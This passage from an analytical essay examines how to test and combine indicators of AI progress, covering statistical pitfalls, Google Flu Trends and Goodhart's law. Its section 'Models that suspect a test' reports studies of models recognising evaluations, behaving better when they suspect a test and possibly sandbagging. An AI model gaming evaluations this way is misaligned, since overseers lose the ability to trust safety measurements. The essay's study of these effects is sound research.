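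*Confidential reporting to an agency* would protect trade secrets better. Cotra thinks it would be better than no disclosure but worse than publication. Australia's Productivity Commission, where Cotra's interviewer Rob Wiblin used to work, can demand almost any document from any company in the country but rarely does. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR had to leave out.

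*Outside assessors* can see far more than the public and, unlike an agency bound to secrecy, can publish their conclusions. At Anthropic, METR could also say publicly when a redaction affected its findings. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future.

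Even so, METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

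Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR published its findings the same week, twelve weeks after its staff started work at the company. Developers could shorten that delay by publishing a few figures that reveal little about their methods, such as quarterly test scores and the share of code changes that no person reviewed, and letting assessors check them afterward.

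## Testing whether an indicator leads

Developers' internal figures are closer to the target than anything outsiders can collect, but a series can be close to its target without moving before it. Finding out whether it does takes a test, and economists and epidemiologists have gotten such tests wrong with much longer records than anyone has for AI. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the target, the reference series that will represent it and the expected lead before looking at how the series line up.
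2. Compare growth rates, not levels.
3. Check whether the proxy improves on a forecast made from the reference series' own past.
4. Use the figures as publishers first released them, not as they later revised them.
5. Forecast values that nobody knows yet, and score the forecasts when the values arrive.

For example, a tester might write that growth in job ads for people who build training environments should predict growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index four months later. This claim can fail because it specifies the lead time. Otherwise, the tester could also count a match at one month or nine months as a success.

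### How chance produces a lead

Almost everything connected with AI has been rising, and any two steadily rising series are correlated. Suppose AI preprints grow by 3% a month and the number of electric scooters in Lisbon grows by 5%, each with independent random variation of about 10% around its trend. Over five years, the logarithms of the two series would have a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation between their monthly growth rates would be close to zero, as it should be for unrelated series.

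*Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003) reports that an index of current economic conditions and US economic output have a correlation of 0.997 in levels and 0.804 in quarterly growth rates. The relationship is real because both series measure the same economy, but only the growth-rate correlation is good evidence of it.

Growth rates are noisier than levels, and they help only when the target changes pace, which AI capability has rarely done.

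Five years of monthly data also contain less information than 60 observations suggest. Many series change slowly, so each month's value largely repeats the last. *Autocorrelation* measures this as the correlation between a series and its own previous value. For two unrelated series with autocorrelations *r*₁ and *r*₂ that fade steadily at longer gaps, *n* observations are worth about this many independent ones as evidence on their correlation:

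*n*ₑ = *n* · (1 − *r*₁*r*₂) / (1 + *r*₁*r*₂)

If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, 60 months of data are equivalent to about six independent observations (60 × 0.19 / 1.81). A correlation would then have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.25 for 60 independent observations.

Measuring more often doesn't solve this problem. The same two series measured weekly would have autocorrelations of about 0.976, and 260 weeks of data would still be equivalent to about six independent observations. Similarly, daily readings don't make up for the short history of a rental price that has existed for two years.

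Switching to growth rates usually helps. If the monthly growth rates have autocorrelations of 0.3, 60 months are equivalent to about 50 independent observations. Growth over longer periods is less noisy but loses some of this benefit. When six-month growth is calculated every month, each rate shares five of its six months with the next, so 60 rates are equivalent to about 15 independent observations.

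Searching through many candidates creates false leads even when each test is sound. An analyst who tries 20 series at 13 lags, from zero to 12 months, runs 260 tests. At the 5% level, about 13 will look significant even if none of the series is related to the target. These false positives will probably cluster, because a series that happens to match at four months often matches at three and five as well, and the analyst could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

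One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 60 independent observations, this raises the required correlation from 0.25 to about 0.46. Choosing one series and one lead in advance also avoids the problem, unless 19 other analysts do the same with other series and only the one who finds a significant correlation publishes.

### Google Flu Trends

Google once tested 50 million candidate indicators against the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published that share one to two weeks late, while Google could count flu-related searches within about a day.

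Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, describe how Google built the indicator. Its engineers took weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the US from 2003 to 2007. Software then compared each one with the CDC's figures, and the 45 best matches became the model. (Searches about high school basketball were in the top 100, because its season coincides with the flu's.)

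The engineers checked for overfitting by leaving out one flu season at a time and predicting it from the others, and the model passed. But the data covered only ordinary winter seasons, so the check couldn't show how well the model would predict an unusual one.

Google launched the service in November 2008. Olson and colleagues compared the model's fit with its later performance, using R², the share of the variation in official figures that the estimates account for:

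| Area | R² while fitting the model | R² from March 2007 to August 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The main reason for the drop was the H1N1 flu pandemic, which reached the US in the spring of 2009. Google's live estimates picked up only about 3% of the excess flu-like illness that the CDC recorded in that first wave. In New York City, 14.3% of emergency visits were for flu-like illness at the peak, while Google's estimate for New York State reached 1.4%.

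*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) investigated the failure for Google and the CDC. The correlation between the model's estimates and official figures had dropped from 0.91 before the 2009 pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. Almost half of the searches the model counted were about complications of flu, including many for "pnumonia," and people made fewer of these searches than the old relationship implied. The season may also have mattered, since people may describe the same illness differently in spring and winter. Searches for "swine flu" were popular, but the model couldn't use them because they had no history of matching flu levels.

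In September 2009, Google introduced a new model based on about 160 searches, most of them directly about flu symptoms. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave, but Google had fitted the model to data from that wave. Google also replaced its past estimates with the new model's. The new estimates captured 94% of the spring wave's excess illness, so to anyone who downloaded the series later, the indicator would have appeared to have detected the pandemic.

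The new model failed in the opposite direction in the winter of 2012–13. It put the national peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, three weeks after the actual peak of 6.1%, and overestimated the season's excess illness by a factor of 2.7. Its R² for that season was still 0.90, because correlation ignores scale. A proxy that is always double its target correlates perfectly with it. Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed, and that the epidemic's timing, geography and age distribution differed from those of the epidemics used to fit the model. They don't establish which of these mattered most.

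*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) gives a more favorable assessment. It notes that earlier critics had compared Google's estimates with final CDC figures, which weren't available at the time. Kandula and Shaman compared both Google's estimates and the CDC's *first* figures with the final ones. Outside the 2012–13 season, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times the CDC's, although its estimates came out nearly a week earlier. When Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of data from both sources, the error fell by 44%, to below that of the CDC's first figures. Google had closed the service in 2015, before this correction was published.

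### The leading index as people saw it at the time

Revisions to past values are also the main problem in testing the US composite leading index. The index currently combines ten series, such as building permits, stock prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. Diebold and Rudebusch (1989) used formal scoring rules to evaluate its warnings of turning points. In a 1991 paper, they asked whether the index would have helped forecasters at the time predict industrial production.

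Diebold and Rudebusch collected the index as the government had published it in each month from December 1968 to 1988. Economists call each month's version a *vintage*. The December 1968 vintage covers January 1959 to October 1968, and the next one adds a month and may revise any of the earlier figures. For each vintage, they compared forecasts of production based only on past production with forecasts that also used the index.

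As *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data* (Heij, van Dijk and Groenen, 2009) summarizes the result, the index substantially improved forecasts of production when they used the final, revised data, but the benefit disappeared completely when they used the vintages (the data available at the time). With the vintages, forecasts based only on past production were often the best.

Revisions can be large. Annual growth of industrial production in the second half of 2007 was 0.8% in the first figures and 2.2% in later ones. The makers of the index have also changed its components several times. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the makers had picked series with good records. If so, the revised index would "predict" recessions that had helped determine its components.

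McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked for the index's publisher, the Conference Board, dispute this. They attribute most changes to the quality and availability of statistics, though they concede that a new list of components in 1996 removed two false alarms from the record. They also repeated the test for 1968 to 2002, predicting growth in the index of current conditions instead. Averaged over 36 models, adding the leading index cut the squared error by 34% with revised data and by 8% with the data available at each date. By their own figures, someone using the index at the time would have gotten about a quarter of the benefit measured with revised data.

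They also compared two lists of components. The 1989 list cut forecast error by 16% up to 1996 but made forecasts slightly worse over the whole period from 1989 to 2002, so it must have done badly after 1996. The 1996 list cut the error by 17% before 1996, when its designers could already see the data, and by 12% over the whole period. These averages imply that it helped little or not at all after 1996, although those years included only one recession.

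Heij and colleagues then got the opposite of both earlier results. Using vintages from 1989 to 2009, they found that the index cut the error for industrial production by 10% to 15% but didn't help for current conditions. They also point out that most of the models in a later version of McGuckin and Ozyildirim's work used some values that would not have been available yet. Whether the index leads therefore depends on the target, the decade and the details of the test, even though its record goes back to 1959.

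AI series change after publication too. The AIID's counts for the most recent months rise as late reports arrive, which Abraham and colleagues had to adjust for, and OpenAI's reported revenue fell when the definition of revenue changed. Testing such a series in five years will require dated copies saved from now on. It will also require a reference series, and few AI harms have one as good as the mandatory crash reports for self-driving cars.

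### The jump in cyber capability in 2026

AISI's simulated company networks provide a recent example. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The models had no safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, this was a large advance in about eight months.

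The most direct evidence that a public series moved beforehand came from earlier cyber tests. AISI had found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that one model had completed expert-level tasks for the first time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, reached 82% in 2025, against a median forecast of 62%.

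| Series | Before April 2026 | Why it was hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber task length | Doubling about every eight months | Implied steady growth, not a jump |
| Cybench | 82%, well above forecasts | Close to its maximum |
| METR's time horizon | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | Interval of 5.3 to 66 hours; not specific to hacking |
| One-year H100 rent | Up 38% since October | Coding agents and supply problems could explain it |
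| AI preprints | No acceleration | Gave no signal |

An observer could have recognized some of this in time. Cotra wrote in early March that a forecast made only two months earlier was much too conservative, but that was about software tasks in general. If task length doubles every eight months, AISI's trend rises from just over an hour in mid-2025 to about two hours in April 2026 and four in December. AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so faster growth would have been consistent with the trend, but the trend was no reason to expect success against a hardened network by December.

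The available measures also became less useful after April, because the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks and Cybench to measure well. H100 rental prices fell for a while after late May. Results on the hardest network gave no early sign, because the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on it.

A pass-or-fail test can hide steady progress. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 4%, at 99% in 74%, and at 99.9% in 97%. Counting the steps each model completed would give earlier warning than counting how many times it took over the network. The best predictor of December's result was probably April's, which came from a direct test of the same ability on an easier target.

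One episode cannot validate a proxy. Suppose a series rises noticeably in a quarter of all six-month periods, for reasons unrelated to hacking. There is then a 25% chance that it rose before any particular jump in cyber capability, and about three of 12 such series will have risen before that jump. If a series was chosen in advance, the chance that it would rise before each of five separate jumps by luck is only about 0.1%. An analyst would also have to count the rises that no jump followed. For rents, the 2026 episode provides one apparent success and no way to estimate the rate of false alarms.

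### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting future results removes the temptation to choose a series after seeing the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts, but the number is growing. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good, with one large miss on Cybench. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%.

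Forecasts for longer periods look worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that the leaders' six-month predictions would have worked well as predictions for six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

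These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but weaker evidence that company leaders have special insight. All the forecasts covered the same burst of progress, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well. The revenue comparison also depends on how revenue is defined. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. That $10 billion difference is smaller than the $20 billion gap between the two definitions of OpenAI's revenue.

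Simple hit rates are hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, made 69 between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That may be impressive or mediocre, depending on how likely the predictions seemed when it made them.

Forecasts with probabilities avoid this problem. The Brier score of a forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. To test an indicator, a forecaster can make one set of forecasts with it and another without it, and see which scores better.

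Testing whether an indicator improves forecasts can take a long time. Suppose an event happens in half of all six-month periods, and an indicator lets the forecaster correctly give it a 70% or 30% chance instead of 50%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 0.25 to 0.21. That improvement would reach twice its standard error after about 84 independent forecasts, or 42 years for a single target. With 20 independent targets it would take about two years, but probably longer for AI targets because they tend to move together.

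AI forecasters could at least make an indicator easier to test, because the same forecaster could answer hundreds of questions with and without it. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialized ones. It is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how much a 30% rise in GPU rents should change the chance of a jump in capability.

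According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), people who forecast the course of AI have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, economics and culture. A good record of predicting benchmark results may therefore not carry over to predicting misuse.

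## How indicators fail once people respond to them

Google Flu Trends failed even though nobody was trying to manipulate it. AI indicators carry an extra risk, because developers, investors and researchers care what they show. Once a regulator or a trader acts on an indicator, people who stand to gain or lose may change what they do. The indicator can then stop tracking its target, even if it passed every earlier test.

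### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited evidence.

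The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." In his example of school tests, if teachers teach to the test, the scores become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching also gets worse. Campbell did not want to give up on imperfect measures, though, and his paper (reprinted as Campbell, 2011) praises psychologists for making critical use of measures they knew were partly biased.

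The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adjust their decisions to the policy. This can happen without anyone cheating or trying to move the measure.

Suppose a government inspects every company whose largest training run exceeds a compute threshold. Companies might respond by training smaller models and spending more compute on running them. Their reported figures would be accurate, but training compute would no longer predict capability as it used to, which is Lucas's point. If companies also split one run into two on paper, or chose worse training methods to stay under the threshold, that would illustrate Campbell's point. Goodhart's law covers the breakdown in both cases. Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target often want to show that they met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the companies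 they regulate.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which the relationship between a proxy and its target can break down.

*Selection on noise* affects any ranking. A benchmark score is partly ability and partly luck, so the models at the top tend to have had good luck. Suppose ability and test error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points. Models that score 10 points above the mean will then average only 6.4 points above it in ability, because 4² / (4² + 3²) = 0.64. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid it. The correction gives the right average, but it can't identify which of the top models were lucky.

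*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing a measure too far can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common very large errors are. Estimates of harm from incident reports can contain such errors. In one case, a misread entry about 10,000 chatbots dominated the estimate. An agency that sent its investigators wherever estimated harm was highest would have sent them to investigate that entry.

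*Extreme values* cause trouble when a proxy moves outside the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. METR's time horizon has a similar limit at about 16 hours, and competition pushes developers to build models that exceed it. In other cases the instrument works but the analyst's formula is too simple. A formula fitted to short chats, where tokens rise roughly in line with the work done, would greatly overstate the work of an agent that rereads its history at each of 100 steps. *Embedded Agency* considers this mechanism harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because the change is often sharp and comes with little warning.

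*Mistaken causation* matters when someone tries to improve the target by acting on the proxy. Suppose a charity notices that topics with many preprints later produce useful safety tools, and starts paying researchers for each preprint. The researchers' time and skill produced both the preprints and the tools, so the payments may buy only more preprints. A developer can cause a related problem by training a model in general test-taking skills. The model's scores on two benchmarks may both rise, but their agreement is then weaker evidence about the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure.

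*Adversaries* are people whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A bounty for reporting AI incidents could likewise lead people to provoke chatbots into giving harmful answers and then report them.

### Who gains from moving each series

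In this table, "possible" means that someone has both a motive and a method.

| Series | Who could gain, and in which direction | Method and cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental indexes | Futures traders (either way); chip owners (up) | Rentals at unusual prices; cheap if trading is thin | Possible |
| Job postings | Companies hiding a project (down) or impressing investors (up) | Private recruiting or misleading ads; cheap | Possible |
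| Preprint counts | Researchers seeking credit (up); developers protecting methods (down) | Mass-produced papers, which are cheap; withheld papers, which cost some prestige | Both documented, but not as attempts to move the count |
| Token counts | Developers and resellers seeking customers (up) | Automated requests to one's own model; moderate cost | Possible |
| Incident databases | Campaigners and competitors (up); companies at fault (down) | Many weak reports; confidential settlements, which can be expensive | Possible |
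| Developers' own figures | Developers (up for investors, up or down for regulators) | Choice of test, setup, wording or date; almost free | Documented |

Rental indexes will become more tempting to manipulate if futures contracts settle against them. Suppose an index is the average price of 20,000 chip-hours rented each day at $3, and a trader will gain $1 million for every 10 cents that it rises. The trader could raise the average to $3.10 by renting another 5,000 chip-hours a day at $3.50. Over a 30-day settlement period, the trader would overpay by $75,000 and could still use the chips. In a market 100 times as large, the same move would cost $7.5 million, more than the trader would gain. US regulators' worry about manipulation therefore seems reasonable while trading is thin.

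A false job ad wastes recruiters' time and may annoy the people the company wants to hire. Hiding a project is probably easier, since a company can approach candidates directly instead of advertising. A false ad would be more likely to fool an analyst who reads individual ads than one who counts them, because one ad hardly changes a count.

arXiv introduced its bans on careless AI-written work and its monthly cap in response to mass-produced preprints. The people submitting these preprints presumably wanted publications, not a higher total, but they still raised the count. Frontier developers lower it by keeping their methods secret.

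Influencing token rankings would cost a large developer relatively little. Ninth place on OpenRouter took at least 3.4 trillion tokens in one week of November. At 10 cents per million, those tokens would cost $340,000, and a developer that ran the model itself would get much of the money back. OpenRouter might notice such traffic but would have to distinguish it from that of ordinary agents, which also send enormous numbers of repetitive requests.

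Because the AI Incident Database depends on a small group of contributors, a few determined newcomers could flood it with reports, although editors would reject some. A company could keep incidents out of the database by settling complaints on condition that the victims stay silent. Mandatory reporting makes hiding an incident riskier but gives companies a reason to classify serious incidents as minor.

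Developers can distort indicators most easily, because they can choose which true figures to report. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error of 3 points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Developers also choose the test conditions. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found developers often use nonstandard prompts and outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores. The difference between Anthropic's public and private statements about its research speed-up showed that wording matters too.

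### LM Arena and FrontierMath

LM Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the version it released. Sarma and colleagues describe the accusations of manipulation that followed. People who took the ranking as evidence about the released model would have overestimated its appeal to visitors. They would also have learned little about its more dangerous abilities, since visitors reward a pleasant style.

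OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the score could have been entirely genuine. But readers of the announcement could not tell how much of the score reflected ability, because keeping a test secret from the public gives little assurance when the company being tested has the answers.

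Contamination can also happen by accident, when test questions end up in a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed one of the wrong answer choices from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 supplied the missing text correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

### Models that suspect a test

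Models may also respond to measurement. This could distort the reference series that analysts use to test every other indicator. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within months.

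A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter standard, which required signs inside the model that test awareness had affected a real choice. 43% of transcripts met it, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

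Two experiments suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects its results most. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

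In the other experiment, from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. That line also hints at the test's purpose, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

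If models get better at recognizing tests, they can produce a false trend even when their reaction to the tests they recognize stays the same. Suppose models misbehave in 10% of real tasks and unrecognized tests, but in only 2% of the tests they recognize. If the share of tests they recognize rises from 20% to 80%, measured misconduct falls from 8.4% to 3.6% with no change in real use. A model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test would distort the capability series in a similar way, but these experiments concern conduct, not ability.

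### Indicators that change the future

*Reflexivity* means that publishing an indicator or forecast changes the outcome it describes, even if nobody distorts the figures. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chip makers later built their shared plans around that pace, and each feared falling behind if it went slower. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." The trend remained a good forecast partly because companies worked to meet it.

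AI capability trends could be self-fulfilling. If investors expect time horizons to double every four months, they may fund the computing power needed to keep up that pace. High rental prices for computing power may instead lead to lower ones, because they encourage companies to build more data centers.

A warning that leads people to prevent harm can also look like a false alarm. Suppose harm would follow an alarm 80% of the time if nobody responded, and responding prevents half of those harms. Harm will then follow the alarm only 40% of the time. People who drop the alarm for its poor record may lose a good indicator, so anyone who evaluates alarms needs to record how people responded to them.

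### Defenses and the loss of openness

The strongest protection against manipulation is to use *costly signals*, which someone can fake only by spending more than they would gain. A data center's power supply is one example. But these signals mostly measure inputs, which are only a distant cause of misuse, and companies may still hide some of their computing by renting it abroad.

Audits make easy-to-make claims harder to distort, provided that the auditor is free to publish. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring for this review, but a veto makes a series of reviews less informative, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has blocked the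 critical ones. METR expects different terms in future.

*Undisclosed components* prevent people from preparing for a test. Sarma and colleagues recommend private question sets under strict access controls, held by organizations other than the frontier developers. But the public then can't check whether the questions are sensible or the scoring is fair. Secrecy suits a hacking test better than a rental index, since traders are unlikely to trust an index with secret rules, and regulators have already complained about opaque pricing. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

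*Rotation* replaces questions before developers can train on them. Some benchmarks get new questions every month, and others generate them during the test. But a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so the evaluator has to run both on the same models to link their scores. If each link adds an independent error of 2 points, the total error after twelve monthly links is about 7 points (2 × √12), which could hide a modest change in the trend.

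*Cross-checks* compare series that a single party can't easily move together. A company can inflate its own token count more easily than a competitor's measurement of its model or a utility's electricity records. Cross-checks are much weaker when several series come from the same source, as a company's job ads, test scores and productivity figures do. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about forecasters and developers, who share social networks and incentives. They may therefore make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

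Cross-checks require the least secrecy, because they work even when everyone knows the method. If a test's questions must stay secret, the evaluator can publish the method and results immediately and release the questions after retiring them. This lets outsiders check the retired questions for mistakes and keeps developers from training on the current ones.

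## Combining indicators and setting alarm levels

Anyone who follows ten imperfect series eventually has to use them to make a decision. They can average the series into one index or show them separately on a dashboard. Either way, they have to judge how much weight to give agreement among several series and how strong the evidence must be before they act.

### A single index or a dashboard

The maker of a composite index usually divides each series' change by the typical size of its changes, so that a volatile series doesn't drown out a calm one, and then averages the results. The best argument for doing this is that it reduces noise. If nine series have equally large, independent errors, their average has a third of the error of one series. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the error of an average of *n* series, as a fraction of one series' error, is:

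√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine series cuts the error by only 25%, and no number of series can cut it by more than 29%.

An index also has a single track record to score, and its fixed weights stop analysts from quoting whichever series suits their argument that month.

Averaging works well when the components measure the same thing, as several hacking benchmarks might, but rents, job ads and incidents measure different things. Suppose hacking scores jump by four times their usual change while four other series each fall by half of theirs. An index that averages all five would rise by only 0.4 times the usual change, so the jump in hacking scores would be easy to miss.

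A dashboard would show the jump and where it happened, which matters because a leap in hacking ability and a wave of fraud call for different responses. Its weakness is frequent false alarms. If 20 series each give a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one will do so in 64% of months. Waiting until three series give an alarm in the same month reduces that to about 8%. Both figures assume that the false alarms are independent.

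Sarma and colleagues propose a dashboard with five rows: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic value, investment in computing, and capabilities that affect national security. Each row gives the current status, what to watch, and which expert dispute a change would help settle. The dashboard has no weights or thresholds. Its status column was soon out of date. In early 2026, it described models as performing well below experts on FrontierMath and having limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on their own. By December, models had nearly saturated FrontierMath and had taken over AISI's hardened network.

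A sensible compromise is to give each target its own row and combine series into an index only within a row, where they measure the same thing.

### RAND's ratings of six signals

Sarma and colleagues think that triangulation, or comparing several imperfect signals, matters more than finding one definitive metric. They rate six signals of how soon AI might match people at most economically valuable work:

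| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Continued gains from larger scale | Medium | New designs or tests could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record |
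| Economic forecasts | Low | Unclear how fast AI will spread |

According to a note under the table, the ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines," so a high rating doesn't mean that a signal has predicted anything correctly.

The three highly rated signals also overlap. Investment pays for computing power, and some of the forecasts come from models that use computing and investment trends as inputs, so an investment boom could move all three.

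Individual forecasts can also reverse. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the "AI 2027" scenario, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. A year later, his forecasting group expected AI that could replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a feared change, such as a sharp acceleration in hacking ability, is under way this quarter. A signal appears in 50% of quarters with such a change and in 10% of quarters without one, so it is five times as likely when the change is real. By Bayes' rule, seeing the signal multiplies the odds of a change by five, from 2:98 to 10:98, which is a probability of about 9%.

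A second, independent signal of the same strength multiplies the odds by five again, to 50 : 98, or about 34%. If the second signal only echoes the news behind the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at about 9%. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between:

| Chance that the second signal just copies the first | Probability after seeing both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 18% |
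| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even a small chance that one signal copies the other removes much of the benefit of using two. When nothing is wrong, two independent signals both appear in only 1% of quarters, but a copied pair appears in 10%, so copies can account for most double false alarms even when copying is uncommon.

Signals that don't appear are also evidence. If an analyst follows five independent signals of this kind and only two appear, the absence of the other three lowers the probability from 34% to 8%. An analyst who reports only the two that appeared will make the danger look about four times as likely as it is.

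### Looking for shared causes

In their risk models, Murray and colleagues suggest representing a shared cause explicitly. If an attacker's skill affects several steps of an attack, skill enters the model once and each of those steps depends on it. An analyst can do the same with public series by listing events that would move more than one of them without the feared change:

| Possible shared cause | Rents | Job ads | Usage | Incidents | What to check |
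|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular new model | Up | Up, mainly in sales | Up | Up, with more use and more coverage | Release dates |
| Easy funding | Up at first | Up | Up, if sellers cut prices | Little change | Funding rounds and interest rates |
| Wider use of agents | Up | Up, for staff who help customers | Tokens up far more than users | New kinds of accident | Accounts and requests as well as tokens |
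| A burst of news coverage | Little change | Little change | Perhaps up | Up | Mandatory reports, where they exist |

The next step is to see how much of the agreement survives once the shared cause is taken out. Suppose the growth rates of rents and usage have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with a measure of major model releases. The correlation that remains after allowing for releases is:

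(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.22

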